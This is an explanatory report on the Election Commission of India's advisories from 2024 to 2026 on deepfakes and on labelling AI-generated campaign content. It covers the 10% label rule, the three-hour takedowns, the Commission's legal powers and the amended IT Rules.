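# The Election Commission of India's 2025 advisories on labelling AI-generated campaign content

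## What rules on AI in campaigns did India have before 2025?

The Election Commission of India (the Commission) is the constitutional body that runs national and state elections in India. In January and October 2025 it issued advisories telling political parties to label campaign images, audio and video that they had made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, its main instruction on AI in campaigns was a letter to parties dated 6 May 2024, sent in the middle of a general election and aimed at fakes and misinformation. The letter did not require labels, but it introduced the rule that parties must take down an offending deepfake within three hours of learning about it. The Commission has repeated that rule ever since.

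### The Commission, the Model Code and the IT Rules

Article 324 of India's Constitution gives the Commission the power to supervise, direct and control elections to Parliament, the state legislatures, and the offices of President and Vice-President. Many of the Commission's instructions to parties during a campaign rest on this power and on the Model Code of Conduct, non-statutory rules that apply to parties and candidates from the announcement of an election until it ends. The Model Code forbids appeals to caste or communal feeling, for example, and limits criticism of rivals to their policies, record and work.

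In October 2013 the Commission extended the Model Code to what parties and candidates post online. It also requires a committee of officials and experts to certify political advertisements on social media before they appear. Ordinary posts are exempt. According to *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), the Commission's training slides for officials who run constituency elections, a photo or video that a party uploads to its own account does not count as an advertisement. A party could therefore publish a synthetic video on its official account without anyone checking it first.

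India had no law directly governing AI. Online platforms come under their own rules, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules, which the central government made under the Information Technology Act, 2000. These govern how platforms handle unlawful content and users' complaints, and Rule 3A lets users dissatisfied with a platform's response appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. During elections the large platforms also follow a Voluntary Code of Ethics that they drew up in March 2019, which gives the Commission a priority channel for its complaints. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) cites the code's voluntary nature as one reason the Commission struggled to regulate social media that year.

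### Synthetic content in the 2024 general election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* cites an estimate that parties spent about $50 million on AI-generated content they had authorised.

Some AI-generated campaign content imitated dead politicians. M. Karunanidhi, who for decades led Tamil Nadu's governing party, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), died in 2018. On 21 January 2024 the party's youth wing played an AI-generated video of him at its conference in Salem, in which he scolded the national government for "robbing the state" of its share of funds, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024). A month later, he appeared on screen at the launch of a colleague's autobiography, where he spoke for eight minutes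 and praised his son M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister. This was his third such appearance in six months, according to an Al Jazeera report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The voice of Karunanidhi's old rival J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, was also recreated for a message attacking Stalin's government, which the news agency AFP described in Dawn's *Ghost in the machine* (2024).

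Living politicians let campaigns clone their voices. In Rajasthan, volunteers for Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader greeted each of them by name. Gupta and Mathews reported that software had cloned the leader's voice and matched the lip movements to it. Phone calls using AI voice clones were far more common. Nieman Lab, quoting a WIRED report, put their number at more than 50 million in the two months before voting began.

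The fake that caused the greatest political row was made without AI. Somebody had edited footage of Amit Shah, the home minister, so that he appeared to promise to abolish the quotas in public jobs and education for Dalits, tribal communities and other disadvantaged castes. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024), written for the fact-checking site BOOM, explained that in the original footage, from a 2023 state campaign, Shah had promised to end a quota for Muslims in Telangana. The BJP nonetheless accused the opposition Congress party of making a deepfake.

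Deepfakes were uncommon in the 2024 election, though politicians and digital rights groups had expected enough of them to sway the vote. Of the 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published between March and May, 12 concerned AI-generated material (nine voice clones and three deepfakes) and 111 concerned old or unrelated footage. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur had built a detection tool, told BOOM that he had expected 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but had processed 800 to 1,000. Another fact-checker, Logically Facts (2024), debunked 224 items and also found mostly simple edits and old footage. Gupta and Mathews cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh, which found that 1% were AI-generated.

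These counts are based on what fact-checkers chose to check and on small samples from a private messaging service, and none measures an effect on votes. Still, they were made independently and they agree. They cannot show how much AI the parties used openly or with consent, because fact-checkers look for falsehoods. Interviews are a better source for that. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) spoke to 37 people in India in June 2024, including political consultants, influencers, fact-checkers and journalists. They heard of few deceptive deepfakes and a great deal of other AI use. Creators said that fear of prosecution and of losing their reputation had held them back from deception. People who agree to such interviews have some reason to present themselves as careful, and there was also demand for unsavoury work. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media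 firm, told New Lines Magazine that he had turned down 50 to 70 such requests since the previous year.

### The Delhi High Court case

Groups had been pressing the Commission to act since before the vote. SFLC.in's *Joint letter to ECI on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024) called in March for urgent intervention, citing the Commission's constitutional duty to safeguard elections. On 24 April, Lawyer's Voice, a lawyers' organisation, wrote to the Commission about what it called the unchecked use of deepfakes. A week later it took the matter to the Delhi High Court as public interest litigation, which lets a petitioner sue on the public's behalf.

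Thapliyal (2024), in *Can't Pass A Direction In Middle Of Elections, ECI Will Take Action*, reported the hearing of 2 May in *Lawyer's Voice v. Union of India*. The petitioner wanted the Commission either to issue guidelines for verifying video messages, to weed out deepfakes, or to ban deepfake technology in campaigning while the Model Code was in force. It also asked for a report on all deepfakes of candidates and leaders since 1 January, and for an order that Google, Meta and X block such material until the results were out. Its examples were the Shah video, two clips in which the actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan appeared to campaign for Congress, and an AI-generated scene of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister. The petitioner's central complaint was that platforms took between 24 and 48 hours to respond, by which time the damage was done (The Tribune,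 2024).

Acting Chief Justice Manmohan and Justice Manmeet PS Arora declined to issue any of these orders. They held that a court could not draft policy in the middle of an election and that the Commission had its own means to act. The Commission's counsel told them that police had already registered FIRs (first information reports, which open a criminal case) over the videos in the petition, and that X had withheld the accounts concerned. The judges doubted that any technology could stop people from uploading deepfakes. They closed the case the same day, told Lawyer's Voice to submit a fresh representation to the Commission, and asked the Commission to decide on it by 6 May.

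### The advisory of 6 May 2024

The Commission issued its letter on that Monday, 17 days after voting had begun. TaxGuru (2024) reproduces the full text. The Commission addressed the letter to the heads of all recognised national and state parties. It cited the court's directions, under the number W.P.(C) 6186 of 2024, and violations of the Model Code that had come to its attention. New Lines Magazine traces the warning to the Shah video. The two explanations are consistent, since the petitioner had included that video among the examples.

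The letter created no new offence. The Commission began it by reminding parties of eight existing provisions. Section 66C of the Information Technology Act covers the fraudulent use of another person's password, electronic signature or other unique identifier, and section 66D covers cheating by impersonation through a computer or phone. Section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, 1951 makes it a corrupt practice to publish a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct that one does not believe to be true, if it is likely to harm the candidate's prospects. Section 171G of the Indian Penal Code punished similar statements with a fine. The Commission also cited the Penal Code's sections 465 and 469, on forgery and on forgery intended to damage a reputation, and section 505, on statements that stir up enmity between classes. The eighth provision was the Model Code's paragraph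 against criticising rivals on the basis of private life, unverified allegations or distortion.

Nine directions followed. Parties were not to use social media to spread patently false or misleading information, and the Commission expressly included synthetic material that looks authentic and serves to "dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" whoever receives it. Parties were also not to impersonate anyone, post content derogatory to women, use children in campaigning or depict violence against animals. Under the sixth direction, they were to keep their party handles free of deepfake audio or video "which violate the provisions of extant rules and regulations".

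The seventh duty sets the three-hour limit. When "such" deepfakes come to a party's notice, it must take down the post immediately, and in any case within three hours, and must also identify and warn the person responsible inside the party. The three hours start when the party learns of the deepfake, whoever tells it, and the duty covers only deepfakes that are already unlawful. The Election Commission of India's press note of the same day, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), describes the duty more broadly. It applies the three hours to "any such content" after a list that also includes misinformation, derogatory posts about women and the use of children. Parties received the letter, which has the narrower wording.

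The Commission's letter gave no reason for the three-hour limit. The limit is far shorter than the 24 to 48 hours that Lawyer's Voice had complained of, and it matches the time that the Commission gives officials, in its training slides of August 2024, for a first response to a false story. In April 2026 the Commission was still applying a three-hour limit to misleading AI content brought to the notice of platforms, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026).

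The last two directions dealt with material outside a party's control. A party that finds unlawful information, or a fake account resembling its own, must report it to the platform at once. If the platform leaves it up, the party must go to the Grievance Appellate Committee under Rule 3A of the IT Rules, a remedy that already existed and was also open to other users. The three-hour limit did not apply to this process, and the Commission set no deadline for the platform or the Committee.

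### What the advisory did not reach

Every direction on AI in the letter concerns conduct that would be wrong even without AI, whether deceit, impersonation or breaking an existing law. The closing paragraph is the broadest because it covers campaigning in general, not only social media, but in it the Commission asked parties to refrain only from using AI tools that distort information or spread misinformation. The Commission did not ask parties anywhere in the letter to disclose that they had used AI.

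Most of the AI content that parties and their supporters made in 2024 involved no such wrong. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages its subject. They reserve "deepfake" for disparaging portrayals that hide the use of AI. Their four types compare with the wording of the letter as follows.

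| Type | Example from 2024 | Position under the May 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fake (obvious, promotional) | Popular songs in Modi's cloned voice | Outside: nobody is deceived |
| Auth fake (hidden, promotional) | A candidate's speech dubbed into other languages | Outside in most cases: the candidate approved it |
| Deep roast (obvious, derogatory) | Congress's parody video of Modi as a singing thief | Outside the AI directions; the Model Code's limits on criticism still apply |
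| Deepfake (hidden, derogatory) | Ranveer Singh's praise of Modi turned into criticism | Inside |

Read literally, the ban on impersonating another person on social media might cover an AI recreation of Karunanidhi, who was dead and could not consent. But the provisions the Commission listed tie impersonation to fraud and cheating, and an audience that knows he is dead is hardly cheated. The personalised greetings are harder to judge. A volunteer who hears a party leader say his name may well believe that the leader recorded the message for him. He is wrong about that, but not about what the leader wants to tell him, so it would be hard to call the greeting fraudulent. The social media directions did not cover cloned voices in phone calls.

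Harmless material can also become deceptive as people share it. In April 2024 AFP described altered videos of Asaduddin Owaisi, a prominent Muslim politician, singing Hindu devotional songs, one of them posted on Facebook with a joking caption. BOOM later debunked a similar video, in which Owaisi seemed to recite a Hindu hymn, because people were sharing it as real. A label inside the picture is more likely to stay with a forwarded clip than a caption, which is easily lost.

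Some creators had already chosen to disclose their use of AI. Daepp and colleagues report that Jadoun put a visible watermark on his work and joined other technologists in a public pledge of transparency. Such creators seem to have been a minority, since Archis Chowdhury of BOOM told New Lines Magazine that most of the satirical content made with simple deepfake tools carried no label or disclaimer. In September 2024, Gupta and Mathews recommended labelling AI-generated material from parties and candidates. The Commission adopted the idea in January 2025. Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* shows that it justified the new request by citing the "deepening influence" of synthetic content on public opinion.

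## What do the 2025 advisories require?

The Commission set out its labelling rules in three documents. In an advisory of 16 January 2025, it asked parties to label AI content, and in a press note of 9 October, it reminded them to do so as the campaign began in the state of Bihar. It added measurable duties in a second advisory on 24 October. Joy (2025) reported in *Contaminating level-playing field* that this advisory took effect immediately.

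### The January advisory

The first advisory came as Delhi prepared for its Assembly election and, as Joy noted, days after Delhi police registered a case against the Aam Aadmi Party over AI-generated videos of Modi and Shah. Anuj Chandak, a joint director at the Commission, addressed it to the heads of all recognised national and state parties. Deccan Chronicle's *ECI asks parties to adhere to advisory on labeling synthetic, AI content* gives most of the text. Chandak cited the May 2024 advisory and its warning against manipulated content that spreads false information, then asked parties to "also" label synthetic content. The labelling request therefore added to the earlier prohibitions, and labelling a deceptive video did not make it acceptable.

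The Commission asked parties to label any image, video, audio "or other materials" that AI had "generated or significantly altered", using a notation such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". It also asked them to put disclaimers in advertisements and promotional material that used synthetic content, whether online or elsewhere. The requests overlap, but if a leaflet contains one AI-generated photograph, the label belongs on the photograph and the disclaimer on the leaflet.

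The Commission's only standard for the label was that it should be "prominent and easily discernible" (quoted in Storyboard18). It set no minimum size or position and did not ask parties to name the content's maker or keep records. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, criticises the Commission for not mentioning any party's past conduct, since examples of misuse by parties were already public.

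### The press note of 9 October

The Commission announced the Bihar election, along with by-elections in eight other constituencies, on 6 October 2025, and the Model Code took effect that day. Three days later it issued press note ECI/PN/320/2025. Most of the note restates the Model Code's limits on criticising rivals and the 2024 warning against deepfakes. The full title of the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025) also mentions synthetic videos "targeting rival parties/candidates", but the paragraph on labels has no such limit, so it also covers a flattering AI portrait of a party's own leader.

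The press note repeated the January request in firmer language. In January the Commission advised parties, leaders, candidates and star campaigners (prominent speakers a party nominates to campaign for it) to take the necessary measures. In the press note it wrote that they "shall" take them and that it would deal strictly with any violation. It still did not specify a size for the label or a time limit for correcting a missing one.

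### The October advisory

S. B. Joshi, a principal secretary at the Commission, signed the second advisory 13 days before the first of Bihar's two polling days. The Commission sent copies to the chief electoral officers, who run elections in each state and territory, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). This time the Commission alleged misuse, but did not name a party. It complained that hyper-realistic content, including leaders appearing to deliver "electorally sensitive messages", was "contaminating the level-playing field" (LatestLY, 2025).

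The Commission invoked Article 324 and told parties to follow the IT Rules and both of its earlier advisories, as Business Today (2025) reported. The earlier advisories thus still apply alongside the new one. Much of the new wording resembles draft amendments to the IT Rules that the government published two days earlier.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly parties' use of social media | Parties, leaders, candidates and star campaigners, in all media | Parties, candidates and campaign representatives; any image, audio or video used for campaigning |
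| Label | None | Prominent; no set size | 10% of the visible area, at the top for video; first 10% of audio |
| Disclosure | None | Disclaimers in advertisements and promotional material | Name of the maker in metadata or caption |
| Removal | Unlawful deepfakes, within three hours | No new duty | Within three hours, from party handles |
| Records | None | None | Creator details and timestamps |
| Duration | Issued for the 2024 general election; reaffirmed in October 2025 | No end date | All general elections and by-elections, until further orders |

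The term "campaign representatives" would naturally include a consultancy that runs a party's accounts, though press reports of the advisory don't define it. A supporter who makes a video on his own initiative has no duty under the advisory, and neither does the platform that carries it. If a party shares his video as part of its campaign, the party has to label it.

The October duty is also broader than the 2024 social media directions because it applies however the content is distributed. It covers a cloned voice in a campaign phone call and a video of a recreated leader shown at a rally. January's "other materials" could include text, such as a speech or leaflet written by AI, but the October labelling clause lists only images, audio and video.

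### Which edits need a label?

The January advisory set the threshold at "significantly altered" content. The October clause drops the word "significantly" and covers any "synthetically generated or AI-altered" image, audio or video, as quoted in both The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* and Joy.

Read literally, the new wording covers trivial edits. An editor who corrects the colours of a rally photograph with an AI tool has to label it, but one who makes the same correction by hand does not, although the two pictures may look identical. Many phones apply some AI processing to every photograph they take. Software that transcribes a speech and adds subtitles also changes the video, but it doesn't change anything the speaker said or did.

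The Commission probably did not mean to go so far. Its stated concern was content that can "masquerade as the truth", which does not describe subtitles or brighter colours. It also reaffirmed the January advisory in the same document, so a party could argue that "significantly" still applies. But one of the suggested labels is "Digitally Enhanced", which fairly describes colour correction. Labelling everything is safest for a party, but its voters will then see the same notice on a retouched photograph and on an invented speech.

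A workable test would be whether AI has changed what a person appears to say or do, or what a scene appears to show. Under this test, a dubbed speech would need a label because the voice is synthetic, even if the candidate approved every word, while subtitles would not need one. This test is an interpretation that the Commission has not adopted.

In all three documents the Commission introduced its labels with "such as", so they are examples, and a party may presumably use equivalent wording. This matters because much campaigning in India is in languages other than English. The quoted clauses do not require the label to be in the audience's language, although a label the audience cannot read would hardly be "clear".

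### How large is 10%?

A vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so the label must cover at least 10% of them, or 207,360. A full-width band 192 pixels high would cover that area, as would a half-width box 384 pixels high. On a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the full-width band would be 108 pixels high. For a 60-second voice message, the labelling requirement applies to the first six seconds.

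The Commission also specified where the label must appear in videos. The Morung Express and Joy both give the wording as "top hand of the screen". This may be an error for "top band", which would suggest a strip across the full width, but a large box at the top would also satisfy the clause as printed.

A label of the right size can still be cropped out. If an app's preview shows only the middle 1350 pixels of the vertical video's height, it cuts 285 pixels from the top, including the whole 192-pixel label band. The Commission measures the label against the "visible" display area, which suggests that the requirement applies to what the viewer sees. A careful party would therefore have to check how its video looks in each app, and perhaps place the label somewhat below the top edge.

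The quoted clause does not specify how long a video label must remain on screen, but the better reading is that it must stay throughout. The Commission measured audio labels as a share of the running time and video labels as a share of the picture. A video whose label disappears after three seconds also does not "bear" a label for the rest of its length. Keeping the label on screen throughout also ensures that it appears in any short extract that people forward. However, a party that showed the label only at the start could point out that the clause sets no duration, an ambiguity the Commission could have removed by adding one word.

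The audio rule is also unclear. In the quoted text, the label covers the "initial 10% duration", which seems to mean that it fills that time, but Storyboard18 describes a label announced during the first 10%. The 60-second message would need six seconds of disclosure under the stricter reading, but only a single "AI-generated" at any point in those six seconds under the looser one. The stricter reading is awkward for long recordings, since a 30-minute speech would open with three minutes of warning. A ten-second greeting would have only one second for the label, barely enough to say the words.

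Waghre records that critics of the government's draft rules, which also used a fixed percentage, called it arbitrary and questioned whether labels would slow the spread of synthetic content at all.

### Naming the maker and keeping records

Synthetic campaign content must "prominently disclose" the name of the entity responsible for generating it, "in the metadata or accompanying caption". A name that appears only in the metadata is not prominent to voters in any ordinary sense. Metadata is information stored inside a file, such as its date and author, and people watching a video in an app do not normally see it. Many services also remove it when they process an upload. The name may still help an investigator who obtains the original file.

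The word "or" still lets the party choose between metadata and a caption. A party that doesn't want voters to know which consultancy made its attack video can put the consultancy's name only in the metadata and, on a literal reading, comply. A caption at least reaches the first viewer. The Commission could also have required the name in the visible label, which has to be part of the picture.

It is also unclear whose name the party should give. If a party commissions a video from a consultancy that uses a technology company's software, all three could be considered responsible for generating it. The software company is the least likely candidate, since voters would not learn from its name who was campaigning. The wording does not make clear whether to name the party or the consultancy, so naming both would be prudent.

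The record-keeping duty partly makes up for weak public disclosure. Parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material, with creator details and timestamps, and produce them when the Commission asks. The Commission could use these records to trace a video to its maker even after the caption and metadata were gone. It could also compare a party's records with what appeared on its accounts and ask about anything missing.

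As Joy and Storyboard18 describe the duty, it gives voters and researchers no access to these records. Their accounts mention no retention period or standard format, and do not specify whether a timestamp should mark when the party made an item or when it published it. Personalised content makes the gap more serious, because it is unclear whether a cloned greeting sent to a million volunteers, each addressed by name, counts as one item or a million.

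### Using a person's face or voice

The Commission told parties not to publish or forward content that is "unlawful and misrepresents the identity, appearance, or voice of any person" without consent, in a manner "reasonably likely to mislead or deceive the electorate". The Morung Express and Joy report nearly identical wording. The word "and" makes unlawfulness one of several conditions, so on that reading the Commission has banned only what some other law already forbids.

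Other accounts describe a broader prohibition. Storyboard18 doesn't mention unlawfulness and describes a ban on any misrepresentation without consent that could mislead voters. Waghre treats unlawful content and the use of a person's likeness without consent as two separate prohibitions. The difference matters for a fake that deceives people without clearly breaking a law, such as an invented clip of a rival praising a popular policy. The narrower reading is better supported because it follows the reported wording most closely. However, it makes the clause nearly redundant, and a body that writes a new prohibition usually intends it to add something.

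Even the narrow version changes the test for deception. In 2024 the Commission wrote of synthetic material that serves to "dishonestly or fraudulently deceive". Under the October clause, the test is the probable effect on voters, so a party could breach it without intending to mislead anyone. The clause also covers "forwarded" content, so a party cannot excuse itself by showing that someone else made the clip. A label helps the party's case by making deception less likely, but it is not a complete defence if the clip would still fool voters.

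### What must come down within three hours?

The removal clause is the most troublesome part of the advisory. According to Joy, parties should remove any AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video, as well as misinformation and "manipulated content", from their official handles within three hours of its "being noticed or reported". As Joy describes it, the clause covers AI content even when it is accurate, harmless and labelled.

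Suppose a party posts an animated version of its manifesto and meets every labelling duty, with a full-width label and the maker's name in the caption. Read literally, the removal clause would still require the party to delete the animation within three hours of anyone noticing it. The labelling rules would then be pointless, because parties could never keep labelled content online.

The Commission almost certainly meant something narrower than the literal reading. The Morung Express introduces the clause as applying to content that violates the advisory, and its quotation has an ellipsis right after "manipulated content", where qualifying words may have been omitted. Storyboard18 refers to "violative or misleading content", and officials were using similar limits in 2026. If the clause was issued with the literal wording, it was loosely drafted, and it is not good evidence that the Commission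 wanted harmless labelled content removed.

It is unclear whether the three-hour takedown clause applies to content whose only fault is a missing label. If the clause covers every violation of the advisory, the time limit helps enforce the labelling rule, and a party must take down an unlabelled but harmless AI picture, though it could presumably post it again with a label. If the clause covers only misleading or unlawful content, the limit does not enforce the labelling rule, and the picture may stay up even though the party should have labelled it.

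The clause applies to official party handles, so it seems to exclude candidates' personal accounts, although candidates must still label what they post there. It is also unclear what starts the three-hour period. Waghre notes that the 2024 advisory neither named a mechanism for notifying parties nor defined what counted as notification. The phrase "noticed or reported" does little to fix this because it does not specify who must notice the content or where a complainant should report it. LatestLY reported that parties also keep their 2024 duties over unlawful content and fake accounts outside their control.

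### The rules in the 2026 state elections

Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry held Assembly elections in spring 2026. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), a press note of 19 April, again required parties, candidates and campaign representatives to use the three labels and disclose the "originating entity". SCC Online's *Elections 2026* (2026) summarises the disclosure duty as giving details of the content's source. The press note omits the 10% minimum and the choice between metadata and a caption.

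The size rule still applied despite the omission. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reported that Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer, Archana Patnaik, included it in instructions for the state's election. Labels had to cover at least 10% of the display area or the first 10% of an audio clip. Parties also had to remove "misleading or unlawful" content from their handles within three hours of a report, which supports the narrower reading of the removal clause.

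The newspaper's account also differs from the October advisory on disclosure. It says the maker must disclose responsibility "if the content misrepresented identity, voice or appearance without consent", as though disclosure made such content acceptable. In the October advisory, the duty to disclose and the ban on misrepresentation are separate, so the newspaper has probably combined them by mistake.

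Patnaik's instructions also set deadlines for the older system of pre-checking political advertisements. Recognised parties and candidates had to apply for certification at least three days before broadcast, and unrecognised parties and other applicants at least seven days before. Deccan Chronicle does not report that the certifying committees had to measure AI labels, though they could have done so when reviewing an application.

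As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have replaced or amended the October advisory. The advisory runs until further orders, so the Commission did not repeal the 10% figure by leaving it unmentioned in April. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) lists seven states due to vote between February and December 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and Gujarat. The same standard will apply in those elections unless the Commission changes it first.

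## What legal force do the advisories have?

The Commission very probably had the power to issue the October advisory, and it can punish a party that ignores the advisory. But no statute backs the labelling rule, and the Commission has not said how it would penalise a missing label. It would have to rely on powers it developed for other kinds of misconduct.

### What Article 324 allows

The leading decision is the Supreme Court of India's *Mohinder Singh Gill & Anr. vs. The Chief Election Commissioner* (1977). In March 1977 a mob destroyed ballot papers during the count in Ferozepore, Punjab. Gill, the Congress candidate, was ahead by 1,921 votes before the postal ballots. The Commission cancelled the poll in the entire constituency and ordered a new one. Gill's counsel argued that Article 324 gave the Commission only the powers spelled out in the election statutes.

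The judges called Article 324 "a reservoir of power" for situations the law does not cover, since legislators cannot foresee everything. They also required the Commission to obey any valid election law and to act fairly and in good faith, which can include hearing those it is about to penalise.

Gill's case concerned one order about one constituency. In *Kanhiya Lal Omar v. R. K. Trivedi* (1985), the Court considered whether the Commission could also make general rules. The petitioner challenged the Symbols Order of 1968, under which the Commission recognises parties and allots election symbols. According to the headnote on Indian Kanoon, he argued in part that the government could not pass its rule-making power on to the Commission. The Court dismissed the petition and held that a "direction" under Article 324 may be a general instruction for many people to follow.

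The Supreme Court of India (2026) reaffirmed on 27 May, in a case about the revision of Bihar's electoral roll, that the Commission keeps its constitutional power even after Parliament has legislated on elections, but cannot use it to override an express statutory command. The judges also quoted a 2002 ruling that the Commission can "fill the vacuum till there is legislation on the subject". That ruling is a close precedent for labelling because it concerned what voters may know about candidates' criminal records and assets.

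Parliament has passed no law on labelling synthetic campaign content, so the October advisory fills a legal gap. Its legal position would be different if a statute had already settled the matter. In *A. C. Jose v. Sivan Pillai* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the Commission for using voting machines in Kerala when the election rules provided for ballot papers.

The advisories' legal force may depend on their wording rather than their title. In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it "advises" parties to label AI-generated content, as quoted by Storyboard18, and a party could fairly argue that declining advice is not disobedience. The October advisory is worded as a direction. In it the Commission wrote "shall" and invoked its plenary powers under Article 324, according to Storyboard18.

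### Penalties for a missing label

The October advisory, as reported, includes no penalty for a missing label. Joy, who quotes it at the greatest length, mentions none, and the only consequence The Morung Express reports is that the party must take the content down. Patna Press, a local outlet, reported that officials in Bihar would treat unlabelled AI content as a violation of the Model Code, which would allow the Commission to respond as it usually does to campaign misconduct.

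The Commission's mildest sanction is censure, a public reprimand. It can also bar a politician from campaigning for a few days. In April 2019 it barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, for 72 hours and the opposition leader Mayawati for 48 hours, over speeches that appealed to religious feeling. Such bans are suited to misconduct by a speaker who can be identified. An unlabelled video on a party's social media account may have no obvious author, although one could be identified from the records that parties must now keep.

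Courts do not always accept these penalties. In 2020 the Commission removed the Congress leader Kamal Nath from his party's list of star campaigners for breaches of the Model Code. The Supreme Court suspended the order and questioned whether the Commission had any power to decide who campaigns for a party.

The heaviest sanction is in paragraph 16A, which the Election Commission of India added to its Symbols Order in February 1994. If a recognised party defies the Model Code or the Commission's "lawful directions and instructions", the Commission may suspend or withdraw its recognition. The Commission must first consider the circumstances and give the party a reasonable chance to show why it should keep its recognition. A party that loses recognition can lose the exclusive use of its symbol, which many voters rely on to find it on the ballot.

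On its face, paragraph 16A covers the October advisory. The Commission has used this power before, when it suspended the recognition of the National People's Party in 2015 for failing to file its election accounts. Still, it seems very unlikely to take away a national party's symbol over an unlabelled cartoon. The threat becomes credible only after repeated and open defiance. Paragraph 16A also does not apply to independent candidates or to registered parties that lack recognition.

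Police can act only if someone has committed an offence, and leaving off a label is not in itself an offence. A fake may amount to forgery, impersonation or incitement whether or not it is labelled. The offence that comes closest to covering a missing label alone is disobeying a public servant's order, under section 223 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Penal Code in July 2024. A prosecutor would have to show that the advisory was an order covered by that section and that ignoring it caused, or tended to cause, obstruction, annoyance or injury.

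A losing candidate could also ask a High Court to void the result. Section 100 of the Representation of the People Act allows this where a breach of the Constitution, the Act, or rules and orders made under the Act has "materially affected" the outcome. The Commission issued the advisory under the Constitution, not the Act, so it is doubtful that breaching it would count. The candidate would also have to show that the missing label changed the result, which would be nearly impossible.

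The *Gill* judgment affects how a party could challenge a penalty. Article 329(b) of the Constitution bars most court challenges to the Commission's conduct of an election until the election is over. The Court read the bar widely, to include steps the Commission takes to further the election, so a party penalised mid-campaign might have to wait. Once a court hears the case, it must judge the order by the reasons stated in it, so the Commission could not defend a vague order by supplying better reasons later.

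Brazil's electoral court has been much more explicit. Its Resolution 23.732, approved in February 2024, requires labels on AI-assisted campaign material and bans synthetic audio or video that harms or favours a candidacy, even when the person shown has consented. A candidate who uses deepfakes can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. Brazilian researchers still found that violations were hard to detect and that campaigns could not be relied on to declare their use of AI.

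### The IT Rules after February 2026

On 22 October 2025, two days before the October advisory, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft amendments to the IT Rules. The draft set the same 10% minimum for labels as the advisory, so for a few months it looked as though parties and platforms would have to meet a single standard.

The ministry issued the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They dropped the percentage and instead require visual labels to be prominent and easy to notice, and audio clips to open with a spoken disclosure. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes the other duties. Platforms that offer AI tools must attach permanent metadata, including an identifier that links the content to the platform's system, and must not let users remove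 it. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the uploads confirmed as synthetic.

| | October advisory | IT Rules since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Parties, candidates and campaign representatives | Online platforms; users of large platforms must declare synthetic content |
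| Content | Any AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video used for campaigning | Synthetic content that appears real, with exceptions for routine editing |
| Label | At least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent, with no set size |
| What starts the three hours for removal | The party notices the content or receives a report | The platform receives a court order or an authorised government notice |
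| Consequence of a breach | Removal; no stated penalty, but the Commission's general sanctions may apply | The platform may lose its legal protection for what users post |

The IT Rules' definition covers only content that a viewer could mistake for a real person or event. An obvious cartoon of a rival falls outside it, but a party that publishes one must still label it under the advisory. The IT Rules also exempt colour adjustment, noise reduction and other good-faith edits. The Commission left open whether trivial edits need a label, and the ministry has settled this only for platforms.

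The three-hour limit also starts differently for parties and platforms. A party's three hours start when a voter reports a deepfake to it, but a platform's start when it receives an official order, not a voter's complaint. Before February, platforms had 36 hours to obey such an order (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*).

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, provided the platforms exercise due diligence. Under the amended rules, a large platform that knowingly permits synthetic content that breaches them has failed to exercise due diligence, so it loses this protection and can be sued or prosecuted over the content. Platforms that break the rules are not automatically fined.

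### Would a statutory rule be stronger?

One campaign consultant objects that India's precise labelling standard, 10%, is in an advisory with no defined sanction, while the binding IT Rules set a standard so loose that people can argue over whether a label meets it. He proposes turning the advisories into a permanent instrument that would keep the 10% figure, ban synthetic portrayals that could mislead voters about their authenticity, and set graduated consequences. The consequences would range from censure to a referral under section 123 of the Representation of the People Act, on corrupt practices, when a fake defames a candidate.

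He has disclosed that his firm advises parties and has produced synthetic or AI-assisted campaign material, and that some of his proposals would regulate his own industry. This work gives him practical knowledge of the business, but also an interest in which rules the Commission chooses, since an established consultancy can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

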